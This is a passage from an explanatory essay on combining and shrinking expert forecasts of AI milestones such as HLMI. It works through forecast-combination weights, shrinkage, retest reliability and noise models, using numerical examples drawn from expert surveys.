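The identity compares the mean only with the experts who produced it. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is never greater than the average individual's. More disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate. The social scientist Scott Page has argued that large diversity implies a small error, which *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls a basic mathematical mistake. The average individual error can rise along with the diversity. If a sixth expert joins the five and says 60 years, the variance rises from 99.6 to 403, but the squared error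 of the mean also rises, from 64 to 256.

The proof also requires m to be the ordinary mean of the same forecasts. If m is instead a median or a forecast from outside the panel, a w between 0 and 1 can give the lowest average error for some outcomes.

### Why a pooled regression gives disagreement no value

If every expert forecasts every milestone, an analyst cannot tell whether disagreement with the panel is informative by regressing past outcomes on the panel's mean forecast and each expert's deviation from it. A positive coefficient on the deviation would suggest that milestones tend to arrive early when an expert forecasts an earlier date than the others. But in such a balanced panel the coefficient is exactly zero, whatever the experts know and however many milestones are included.

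The proof, also worked here, uses the same fact about deviations. Write Tⱼ for the outcome of milestone j, mⱼ for the panel's mean forecast of it, and dᵢⱼ for expert i's deviation from that mean. The regression has one row for each pair of expert and milestone, and fits

Tⱼ = a + b mⱼ + c dᵢⱼ

For any one milestone, Tⱼ and mⱼ are the same in every row, while the deviations add up to zero. The deviations are therefore uncorrelated with the panel means, and least squares gives c the value it would have if mⱼ were absent:

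c = Σⱼ (Tⱼ × Σᵢ dᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ Σᵢ dᵢⱼ² = 0

The inner sum in the numerator is zero for every milestone, so c is zero whatever the data are, even if one member of the panel had perfect foresight. An analyst who ran this regression would be wrong to conclude from it that experts' disagreements contain no information.

A pooled regression can hide an expert's skill. Suppose expert A forecasts 4 years for one milestone and 10 for another, while expert B forecasts 8 and 20. The milestones arrive after 5 and 12 years, earlier than the panel means of 6 and 15, so A was right to forecast earlier than the mean both times. If the analyst regresses the error of the mean on each expert's deviations from it separately, the coefficient is 0.59 for A and −0.59 for B. These coefficients imply keeping more than half of A's deviation and moving in the opposite direction from B's. A pooled regression fits one coefficient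 to both experts, and their opposite effects cancel to give zero.

Comparing each expert with the mean of the other experts doesn't avoid the problem. The coefficient on the deviation then becomes b/N, or 0.02 in a panel of 50 with b equal to 1, and its only effect is to put the expert's own answer back into the mean.

Anyone who argues for taking some experts' forecasts at face value, without shrinking them toward the group estimate, therefore has to specify those experts, or the kinds of expert, in advance, because in hindsight someone has nearly always beaten the group. *To combine or not to combine* (2005) describes experiments on the 3,003 data series of the M3 forecasting competition, in which the best individual forecasts did as well as the best combinations. But this finding has little practical value by itself, since the best forecasts were identified using later data.

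Category weights are easier to estimate than individual weights. LEAP has 339 experts in four categories. Testing whether people from the AI industry deserve more weight than economists means estimating three free weights, because the four must add up to one. Weighting each expert separately means estimating 338. However, category weights give an excellent forecaster no more weight than ordinary forecasters in the same category.

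### Weighting experts by their records

Past accuracy is the most obvious basis for identifying better experts in advance. An expert's weight in an average works like a retained share. If one expert has a weight of 0.3 and the others together have 0.7, the combined forecast lies 30% of the way from the others' forecast to the expert's.

John Bates and Clive Granger published the formula for the best weights in 1969. For two unbiased experts with independent errors, it gives expert 1 a weight of

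σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two experts' errors. Suppose the standard deviation is one doubling for expert 1 and two doublings for expert 2. Expert 1 then has a weight of 0.8, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.80. Expert 1 alone would have a variance of 1, and a simple average 1.25. When the difference in skill is this large and the reader knows about it, a simple average is worse than the better expert.

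Correlation between the experts' errors changes the weights sharply. In this example, the best weight for expert 2 falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5 and to −0.33 at 0.8. A negative weight means starting from expert 1's forecast and moving away from expert 2's. Such a weight depends on knowing the correlation accurately, and few readers would trust the weight after a handful of outcomes.

Equal weights are best when all experts' errors have the same variance and every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, fitted a model with these assumptions to forecasts of US growth and inflation from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The model reproduced the gains from averaging almost perfectly, but they show that this match follows under very weak conditions, so it is not evidence that the economists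 are equally skilled. The size of the gains is more informative. Averaging many forecasters cut the squared error by about 20% for growth and 40% for inflation compared with a single typical forecaster, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first five to ten people.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Weights based on skill often fail to beat equal weights, even though in theory they should whenever skill differs. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested a range of methods on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, including weights based on past performance and estimates of the optimal weights. Only a few methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment on data not used to set the weights, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.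 When many methods are tested, some will win by luck, and after allowing for this, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the gains would last.

Simple averaging is still the usual practice. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes the dominant baseline for surveys as averaging whatever forecasts have come in, and uses that average as the main benchmark for a new method.

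Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, trace the problem to errors in the weights themselves. The theory treats the best weights as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past errors, so the weights contain noise of their own. With two experts, and a weight whose noise is independent of their current forecasts, the variance of the combined forecast increases by

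variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

If two equally good experts have independent errors of variance 1, their simple average has an error variance of 0.5, and the difference between their forecasts has a variance of 2. Trying to find the better expert by estimating a weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 to the error variance of the combined forecast, an increase of 16%. When the noise in the weight is related to the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even if both experts are unbiased.

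In a simulation, Claeskens and colleagues combined two forecasts of an artificial data series, estimated the weights from 30 past observations, and repeated the exercise a million times. When the forecasts were about equally good, estimating the optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with a simple average. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights cut the variance by up to about 15%. A simpler rule that used the variances of the errors but ignored their correlation raised the error variance by at most about 1% in the first case and cut it by up to 14% in the second, which makes it the safer choice when the record is short.

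Thirty outcomes for two forecasts is a lot of data compared with what exists for AI experts. Giving each of the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament a separate weight would mean estimating 168 free weights from the 38 outcomes known at the first count. Economists also get a new growth figure every quarter, whereas HLMI will provide only one outcome, after the forecast is no longer useful.

### Shrinking the weights toward equality

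Shrinkage makes more sense for the weights than for the forecasts of a single date, because a panel has many weights to estimate and the estimates are noisy. Equal weights are a natural target. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, choose the weights for K forecasters by minimising

Σ (outcome − weighted forecast)² + λ Σ (weight − 1/K)²

The first sum runs over past outcomes and the second over forecasters. When λ is zero, the weights fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and as λ grows, they approach 1/K. A Bayesian version moves each estimated weight a fixed fraction of the way toward 1/K, which is the shrinkage formula applied to weights.

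Other methods reach a similar compromise. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) mixes the optimal and equal weights in a proportion set by the data, because equal weights may be biased but have no estimation error. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, require only that the weights be positive and add up to one. This rules out weights like the −0.33 above, and they found it makes optimal weighting workable even with many forecasters.

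Diebold and Shin tested their methods on 23 regular respondents to the European survey, who forecast euro-area growth between 1999 and 2016. They set the weights using the previous 20 quarters, or fewer at the start, and scored the next forecast. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points of growth.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error |
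|---|---|
| Least accurate of the 23 forecasters | 1.74 |
| Median forecaster | 1.53 |
| Simple average of all 23 | 1.50 |
| Weights shrunk toward equality, best λ in hindsight | 1.50 |
| About three forecasters kept, then averaged, best λ in hindsight | 1.40 |
| Average of up to six forecasters with the best recent record, no hindsight | 1.38 |
| Most accurate forecaster | 1.40 |

Shrinking the weights of all 23 forecasters toward equality gained nothing over the simple average, because the best shrinkage strength, λ, was large enough to make them equal. Discarding most of the forecasters and averaging the rest did better. Each quarter, the version without hindsight chose the small group whose average had done best over a recent period, with the length of that period chosen from past results. Its error was 8% below that of the simple average. But with only 65 quarters to score, the improvement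 was not statistically significant, either for this version or for the one with hindsight. An advantage at least as large would arise by chance about one time in nine for the version without hindsight and about one time in seven for the version with it.

The discarding method with the error of 1.40 included the second-least accurate of the 23 forecasters in 25 of the 65 quarters, and never included the second-most accurate. A forecaster with a poor record can still improve an average if their errors offset those of the others. Keeping only the few AI experts with the best individual accuracy could discard people who would improve the group estimate.

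Most AI experts have few scored forecasts, so a method that needs 20 past outcomes is of little use for them. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) proposes setting the weights from current forecasts as well as past accuracy. But the current forecasts alone can't show whether an unusual one is a mistake or an insight.

### Skill or luck

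A good record justifies giving a forecaster more weight only if it reflects skill. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tested this with 309 people who took part in the US survey between 1968 and 2009. They divided each squared error by the average squared error for that quarter, so that forecasting in a difficult period didn't worsen anyone's score, and averaged the results for each person. They then randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among that quarter's participants, repeating this 1,000 times. The shuffled records show how much people's scores would differ if everyone were equally skilled.

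The best record for current-quarter inflation had an average error of 0.000 when rounded to three decimal places. At least one shuffle in 20 produced a record just as good, because some participants made only a few forecasts and could be lucky every time.

The best of the 176 people who had made at least ten forecasts showed some signs of real skill, but the worst differed more clearly from the rest. For current-quarter GDP, the worst participant's squared errors averaged 6.7 times the norm. In 90% of the shuffles, the worst figure was between 2.0 and 3.4. Once D'Agostino and colleagues removed the worst fifth, the remaining records looked much like the shuffled ones. They concluded that most participants have about the same ability, and suggested that the very poor forecasters may not take the survey seriously. On this evidence, leaving out careless respondents helps more than looking for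 the best forecasters.

Using the same survey, Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, instead found convincing evidence that some forecasters really are better. Forecasters' errors are related to each other and to their own earlier errors. The random shuffles did not fully allow for this, but Hounyo and Lahiri used a resampling method that preserves both relationships. This makes weighting by record more promising, though estimating the weights still introduces error.

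Skill can also depend on conditions. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found systematic differences in accuracy among participants in the European survey, and these differences changed with the difficulty of forecasting. Some participants did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. Participants who were more accurate about one economic variable also tended to be more accurate about the others, which lends some support to judging experts on short-term AI questions before trusting their long-term forecasts. But a good record from years of steady progress is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a milestone that depends on a sudden acceleration.

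## How much of an expert's disagreement with the group to keep

Few AI experts have made enough scored forecasts to show how often their disagreements with the group turn out to be right. It is easier to find out whether they would disagree by the same amount if asked again.

### Reliability from repeated answers

Reliability is the right retained share for estimating an expert's settled opinion, and the simplest way to measure it is to ask everyone the same question twice. Each answer is the expert's opinion plus noise. If the noise on the first occasion is unrelated to the noise on the second, the two sets of answers have only the opinions in common, so their covariance equals the variance of the opinions. Dividing that covariance by the variance of one set of answers gives

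reliability = variance of opinions / (variance of opinions + variance of noise)

When the noise is equally large on both occasions, this is simply the correlation between the first and second answers.

The experts in the earlier panel believed the milestone was either 10 or 40 years away. On a log scale, their second answers would on average be half as far from 20 years as their first answers, so the correlation between the two would be 0.5.

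Predicting the milestone itself requires one more number, β. It is the slope from regressing the group's errors (outcome minus group forecast) on D, an expert's settled disagreement with the group about each milestone. The expert is chosen in advance and forecasts many milestones. If β is 1, milestones arrive on average when the expert's settled opinion puts them, while a β of 0 means the disagreement doesn't help predict the outcome.

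A reader sees D plus some noise. The expert's mood on the day doesn't affect when a milestone arrives, so noise leaves the covariance with the outcome unchanged, but it adds to the variance of the stated disagreement. Therefore

slope on the stated disagreement = covariance of D with the group's errors / (variance of D + variance of the noise) = β × reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variance in this expert's stated disagreements that comes from D. If β is 0.6 and reliability is 0.5, the reader should keep 30% of the disagreement. For a less insightful but steadier expert, with a β of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.9, the reader should keep 36%.

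Noise always moves the slope toward zero, but w can still exceed the reliability because β can be greater than 1. β exceeds 1 when an expert has already moderated their answers out of respect for colleagues. If β is 1.25 and the reliability is 0.8, the two effects cancel and the expert's forecast needs no shrinking. For a whole panel treated alike, the slope is zero whatever the reliability, as the pooled regression showed, so the formula is useful only for an expert or type of expert specified beforehand.

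### Forty-nine researchers, three years apart

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to ask the same people about AI timing twice. In 2019 the team wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier HLMI answers. These 49 saw the same definition and form of the question both times.

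The 49 researchers' combined forecast for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The time from each survey to its forecast year grew from 46 years to 57. A shift that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is not statistically significant.

The forecasts also moved in opposite directions depending on the form of the question. Among the 27 people who answered in years, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. Only a little over three years had passed, so their median date moved earlier. Among the 22 who answered in probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which implies later dates. On a test that used all three of each person's answers, the change was significant only in the second group.

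To measure reliability, we need the correlation between experts' first and second answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not report. None of these figures measures it. If an expert who said 10 years and one who said 40 swapped answers, the group's median would stay the same even though both answers had changed by a factor of four. If every expert doubled their answer, the median would double, but the experts' ranking would stay the same and their two sets of answers would be perfectly correlated.

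Their supplement does show a few individual changes, because some milestones were put to only one or two of the recontacted researchers. The numbers below are forecasts of how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of having been reached.

| Milestone | 2016 answer | 2019 answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 200 | 5 | 40 times sooner |
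| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 5 | 10 | 2 times later |
| Write a bestselling novel | 50 | 70 | 1.4 times later |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world (two people) | 1 and 2 | 3 and 30 | At least 15 times later for one of them |

Two of these changes are enormous, and if they were typical, reliability would be very low. But the question also changed, from when a leading laboratory could feasibly reach the milestone (2016) to when someone would reach it and make the result public (2019). The researchers had also seen three years of progress, including large advances in language models. Four milestones are too few to tell how much of the change was noise.

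### 264 panelists, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a larger sample and a shorter gap. Its repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists spread their probability across the levels AI might reach by 2040, which gives each person an expected level.

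According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

One point is a large change on this scale. The average expert's expected level was 7.86 the first time, so someone could move from "about as important as credit cards" to "about as important as electricity" and still count as stable. How much reliability the figures imply depends on how far apart the panelists were to begin with.

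If the changes follow a normal curve, the figures of 15% and 11% imply a standard deviation of about 0.88 points. When the answers have the same variance in both waves,

correlation = 1 − variance of the changes / (2 × variance of the answers)

The table applies this to three possible spreads between panelists.

| Standard deviation between panelists | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 0.20 |
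| 1.0 point | 0.61 |
| 1.5 points | 0.83 |

The same 74% is therefore compatible with keeping a fifth of a panelist's disagreement or more than four-fifths. Even if we knew the exact correlation, it would apply only to this question. Dates for HLMI may well be noisier because they have no upper limit, whereas a ten-level scale limits how far an answer can be from the group's.

### Real changes of mind

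Some of the movement over those nine months reflected real changes of opinion. The mean expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, while random changes of the size estimated above would typically move the average of 264 people by only about 0.05. The share of experts whose most likely level was 8, "technology of the century", also grew from 38% to 53%. The obvious explanation is the AI news from those months.

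If every panelist's forecast rises by the same amount between two surveys, the retest correlation does not change. Individual changes are harder to interpret. A panelist who lowered their forecast while the group raised its own may have answered carelessly, or may have learned something about the limits of current methods. The correlation falls in either case, so a retest after a long gap understates reliability. A retest after a very short gap overstates it, because people remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

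A third round of answers can separate noise from updating. The method, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, uses the fact that noise affects every pair of rounds equally while real changes accumulate. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between rounds one and two, 0.60 between rounds two and three, and 0.45 between rounds one and three. Then

reliability = 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.45 = 0.80

Opinions in neighbouring rounds would correlate at 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so most of the apparent instability in this example comes from people really changing their minds. The method assumes that reliability is the same in every round and that once someone updates, their older opinion has no further influence. A panel that already meets monthly could collect the third round with little extra effort, and its written rationales would help to check whether people who changed their forecasts had a reason.

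Retests also miss the effect of the question's form. In the main 2019 sample, which was separate from the 49, Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered in years gave earlier dates than those who answered in probabilities. The coefficient was −0.57 on the natural logarithm of years, which means their waits were about 43% shorter. With half the sample assigned to each form, this difference adds about 0.17 squared doublings to the variance between respondents. If each person answers the same form both times, a retest counts that added variance as stable disagreement, even though it comes from random assignment.

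### Views on HLMI and on nearer milestones

If experts' HLMI dates reflected a settled view of how fast AI progresses, people with early HLMI dates should also give early dates for narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents in the main 2019 sample. They compared people who had dated the same milestone, regressing the logarithm of that date on the logarithm of the person's HLMI date.

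The slope was 0.067 (standard error 0.165). An expert who expected HLMI to take twice as long as a colleague did also expected the same milestone to take about 5% longer, on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% shorter to 31% longer, which rules out a close link but not a modest one.

Noise in the HLMI answers would weaken the slope, as it does the slope on an expert's stated disagreement. But if the answers' reliability were 0.5, the slope on settled opinions would still be only 0.13. It seems more likely that many researchers treat the two questions separately. A person can expect machines to fold laundry within five years and still think automating every job will take a century. This makes it hard to confirm an unusual HLMI date by checking whether the same expert gives unusual dates for nearer milestones.

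### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's near-even division of variance between uncertainty and disagreement might look like a ready-made value for w. On the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues combined their individual distributions into one pooled distribution, which represents what the average expert predicts. Its variance has two parts:

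total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' central forecasts

The first part, 49% of the total, is stated uncertainty rather than noise, so it does not justify keeping 51% of each disagreement.

Consider two experts whose central forecasts are 10 and 40 years, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. The variances within and between experts are both 1, so the split is 50–50. If both experts would repeat their distributions next week, their answers contain no noise. The best estimate of each expert's opinion is then the answer itself, so w is 1.

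Now suppose that both really believe 20 years, and that they answered 10 and 40 only because of passing moods. The split is still 50–50, but all the disagreement is noise, so w should be 0.

Some of the panel's disagreements are large. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in more than half of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth. The gap could reflect different views of drug development that experts would hold for years, or some of them could be guessing about an unfamiliar industry.

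### Noise as anything unrelated to the outcome

A stable opinion can be useless for prediction. For example, someone may insist every year that AI progress follows the sunspot cycle. This conviction is no more useful for forecasting than a passing mood, and both count as noise in the bias, information and noise (BIN) model from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021).

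The model describes yes-or-no events. It assumes that an unseen quantity Z* decides each outcome, with the event happening if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression Z of that quantity and turns it into a probability. Z* has a variance of 1, and the model's three components are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

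The variance of Z is therefore information plus noise. The best prediction of Z* from Z, after correcting for bias, has a slope of

information / (information + noise)

This has the same form as reliability, but the numerator counts only variation that helps to predict the outcome.

A coin game, adapted from one of their examples, illustrates this. Someone will flip a coin twice, and the forecaster must give the probability of two heads. Before answering, the forecaster sees the first flip and an unrelated flip, but mistakes the unrelated flip for the second. The forecaster therefore says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

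The forecasts are unbiased because they average 25%, the correct probability. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise, and the slope is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one-third. Keeping one-third of each forecast's distance from 25% changes 100% to 50% and 0% to 16.7%. These are the correct probabilities, because when the forecaster says 100%, the first flip was heads and the second hasn't been decided, and when the forecaster says 0%, two heads still come up one time in six.

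Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For simulations meant to resemble untrained participants, they set information at 0.20 and noise at 1.00. That gives a slope of 0.20 / 1.20, or about 0.17, so the adjusted forecast keeps about a sixth of the forecaster's original distance from the usual frequency of such events.

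If those forecasts had a reliability of 0.8, β would have to be only 0.21, so most of what the BIN model counts as noise would be settled but irrelevant opinions. At a reliability of 0.2, β would be 0.83, and most of the noise would be careless variation. The model cannot distinguish these cases without repeated answers from the same experts.

In the tournament, noise reduction contributed most to the benefits of training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together, although the training also aimed to correct biases. The same researchers found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

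The figure of 0.17 applies to distance from a long-run frequency across many events, measured on the scale of Z rather than in probabilities or years, so it is not a value of w for an AI expert's disagreement with colleagues. The analysis also used forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, on questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership. The estimates require many outcomes, and the groups in the tournament answered between 87 and 191 questions, while HLMI is a single event. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of one event "difficult, arguably impossible".

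The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of the noise in their own judgments. A forecaster who knew about it would pull their answers toward the base rate before reporting them, and those answers would look like they came from a cautious person with little information.

### The 2023 answers under three assumptions

An answer of 7 years is about 1.51 doublings below the group's median of 20. At w = 0.5, the reader keeps half of that difference, or 0.76 of a doubling, and the estimate becomes 11.8 years.

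The spread of the 2023 answers determines how much noise each value of w implies. Adamczewski's 15th and 85th percentiles for an even chance of HLMI, 7 and 50 years, are 2.84 doublings apart. If the logarithms of the answers are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 1.37 doublings and their variance is 1.87. At w = 0.5, half of that variance is noise, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.97 doublings, or almost a factor of two.

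| w | One standard deviation of noise changes an answer by a factor of | 7 years becomes | 50 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 41.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 24.0 |

All three values of w are assumptions, because there is no published retest correlation for this question. Readers can use the second column to judge them. A w of about 0.8 is reasonable if a typical researcher might say 20 years one week and 30 the next. For 0.2 to be right, that researcher's answer the next week would have to be about as likely to fall outside the range from 9 to 47 years as well inside it.

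With a w of 0.2, about a third of the answers from researchers who believe the milestone is 20 years away would fall outside that range. With a w of 0.8, two-thirds of those answers would fall between 13 and 31 years. The last two columns show estimates of what each expert thinks. Predicting the date of HLMI would also require a value for β.

### Estimating w, and allowing for doubt about it

The usual way to choose w is empirical Bayes, which estimates w from the same answers that w will shrink. The James–Stein formula also requires a known amount of noise, which a one-off survey does not provide. The 2023 answers have a variance of about 1.87, and dividing that variance into differences of opinion and noise requires outside information.

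Asking even some of the respondents twice would let the analyst estimate the variance of the noise in their answers. The analyst subtracts the group's average shift from each person's change, squares the results, and takes half of their average. This assumes that few people really changed their minds between the two answers.

A small retest leaves w very uncertain. If 49 people answered twice and the correlation was 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.25 to 0.69, and shrinking could move an answer of 7 years to anywhere between 10 and 15 years. With 264 people, the interval would run from 0.40 to 0.59, and the answer would move to between 11 and 13 years.

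A full hierarchical model includes this doubt in its result. It treats each answer as an opinion plus noise, with the opinions drawn from a common distribution whose spread has a range of plausible values. The analyst averages over that range instead of choosing one value of w.

Morris and Lysy compare the James–Stein formula with the full model on their ten New York hospitals. The best hospital's success index was 2.05 standard deviations of noise above the state average. The James–Stein formula keeps a fraction w = 0.31 of that deviation, which reduces the index to 0.64. The full model gives an average w of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and reduces the index only to 0.88. Its margin of error is also larger for this hospital (0.79) than for those near the average (0.66), because an error in w matters most for an extreme observation. An error in w likewise matters most for an expert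 whose date is far from everyone else's.

The full model also avoids a common failure of simpler methods that use only the most likely value for the spread of real differences between experts. That value is often exactly zero, and an analyst who uses it will set w to zero and conclude with complete certainty that all the experts hold the same opinion.

If there is no evidence about w and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the average is 0.5. A reader may reasonably use that value, but it reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't show that half of the experts' disagreement is noise.

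### When some experts are noisier than others

A single w assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If they aren't, each expert needs their own:

w for one expert = variance of opinions / (variance of opinions + variance of that expert's noise)

In Morris and Lysy's full set of 31 hospitals, the smallest had 67 patients and the largest had 1,340. Their preferred model keeps 7% of the smallest hospital's distance from the average and 56% of the largest one's.

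For the 2023 HLMI answers, suppose the variance of opinions is 0.94 squared doublings, as it is when w is 0.5 for the group. A careful expert whose noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling would have a w of 0.79, and an answer of 7 years would become 8.7 years. If a hurried expert's noise had a standard deviation of one and a half doublings, w would be 0.29 and the same answer would become 14.7 years.

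Analysts can tell from caseloads which hospitals have noisy figures, but they have no equivalent measure for experts. Incoherent answers are one sign of noise, and Zhang and colleagues removed 12 people whose stated probabilities did not rise for later dates as they should have. Time spent on the survey and the quality of written reasons may also help, though an analyst should use repeated answers to check that these signs go with lower noise. Confidence is a poor guide because people can be certain of answers they gave carelessly.

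### Extreme answers

The calculations so far assume that opinions and noise both follow normal curves on a log scale, so they give moderate and extreme answers the same w. Some answers are too extreme for that w to suit them. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people when AI would be 90% likely to prove publishable mathematical theorems routinely. The median answer was 45 years and the largest was 60,000. Keeping half of the largest answer's distance from the median on a log scale still gives about 1,640 years.

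How to treat an extreme answer depends on why it is extreme. If people occasionally mistype a number or answer as a joke, the noise has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are more common than under a normal curve. An answer far from the group is then probably an error, and w should fall toward zero as the distance grows. If a few experts sincerely hold very unusual opinions, the distribution of opinions has heavy tails instead, and w should rise toward 1 for the most distant answers. Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage, which limited how far Clemente's high batting average was pulled toward the group, suits the second case and would do badly in the first.

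A follow-up question can show whether an extreme forecast is a real opinion or a mistake. The expert might repeat "60,000 years" and explain why they doubt that machines can do original mathematics, or they might reply "I meant 60." Their first answer alone can't settle this, and the spread of everyone's answers doesn't help much, because opinions and mistakes both produce a few extreme values. For a single important expert, asking again takes far less work than modelling the tails.

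### Answers of "never"

An expert who thinks a milestone may never arrive has no date to shrink, but fitting a curve to the forecast can produce one anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gamma curve assumes the probability eventually reaches 100%. The resulting dates can depend heavily on how the curves are combined. In 2019, two recontacted researchers forecast when AI could group images of unfamiliar objects. One gave an even chance within 10 years, while the other gave a 10% chance within 1 year, 20% within 5 and 25% within 10. The even-odds date was 2033 under one method of combining their fitted curves and 2405 under another. An analyst who treats such differences as disagreement between experts will misjudge both the noise and w.

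The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's two-part question is a better starting point, because a reader can shrink the probability and the conditional date separately. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. If another expert says 20% and 2080, a reader who keeps half of each disagreement gets 50% and 2065.

Probabilities are convenient to combine as odds. The panel's odds are 4 to 1 in favour and the expert's are 4 to 1 against, so the halfway point on a log scale is even odds, or 50%. The panel's date is 24 years after 2026 and the expert's is 54 years after. The halfway point on a log scale is 36 years, which gives 2062. The shrunken forecast is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2062. The probability and the date may need different values of w, since someone can be sure that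 AGI is unlikely but unsure when it would arrive if it did.

An answer of exactly 0% stays at 0% for any w above zero, because its log odds are infinitely far from the panel's. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. At w = 0.5, replacing it with 1% gives a shrunken probability of 17%, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 6%. Shrinking the plain probabilities instead of the log odds gives 40%. The expert may have meant "impossible" or only "too unlikely to bother with", and which they meant affects the shrunken forecast more than any reasonable adjustment to w.

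## Which group average to shrink toward

The examples so far have mostly pulled an expert's forecast toward 20 years, the median answer in the 2023 survey for an even chance of HLMI. The median answer for full automation of labor in the same survey was 70 years. At w = 0.5, an expert's forecast of 7 years becomes 11.8 years with a target of 20 and 22.1 years with a target of 70.

The size of this effect depends on w. Shrinking on a log scale is the same as multiplying powers of years:

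shrunken forecast = answer^w × target^(1 − w)

Making the target 3.5 times longer therefore makes the result 3.5^(1 − w) times longer.

| w | 7 years, with a target of 20 | 7 years, with a target of 70 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 22.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 16.2 | 44.2 | 2.7 |

The choice of group average matters most to readers who shrink heavily. To minimize squared error for a single date, they would set w, the weight on the expert's own forecast, to zero, and their forecast would equal the group average.

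### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

After combining both forms of the question, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047 and of FAOL, which covers every occupation, by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't due to one unusual sample.

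Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after people had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job may have pushed their next answer later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully, or may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although the instructions told them to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage.

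The form of the question also moves the target. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues found an even-odds date 17 years away among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. They also tried an indirect method. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and extrapolated at the same speed. The median result was 19 years. One survey therefore supports all of these targets:

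| Source of the target | Years from 2023 | 7 years becomes, at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents gave years | 17 | 10.9 |
| Extrapolation from progress in each field | 19 | 11.5 |
| HLMI, both forms combined | 24 | 13.0 |
| HLMI, respondents gave probabilities | 34 | 15.4 |
| FAOL, both forms combined | 93 | 25.5 |

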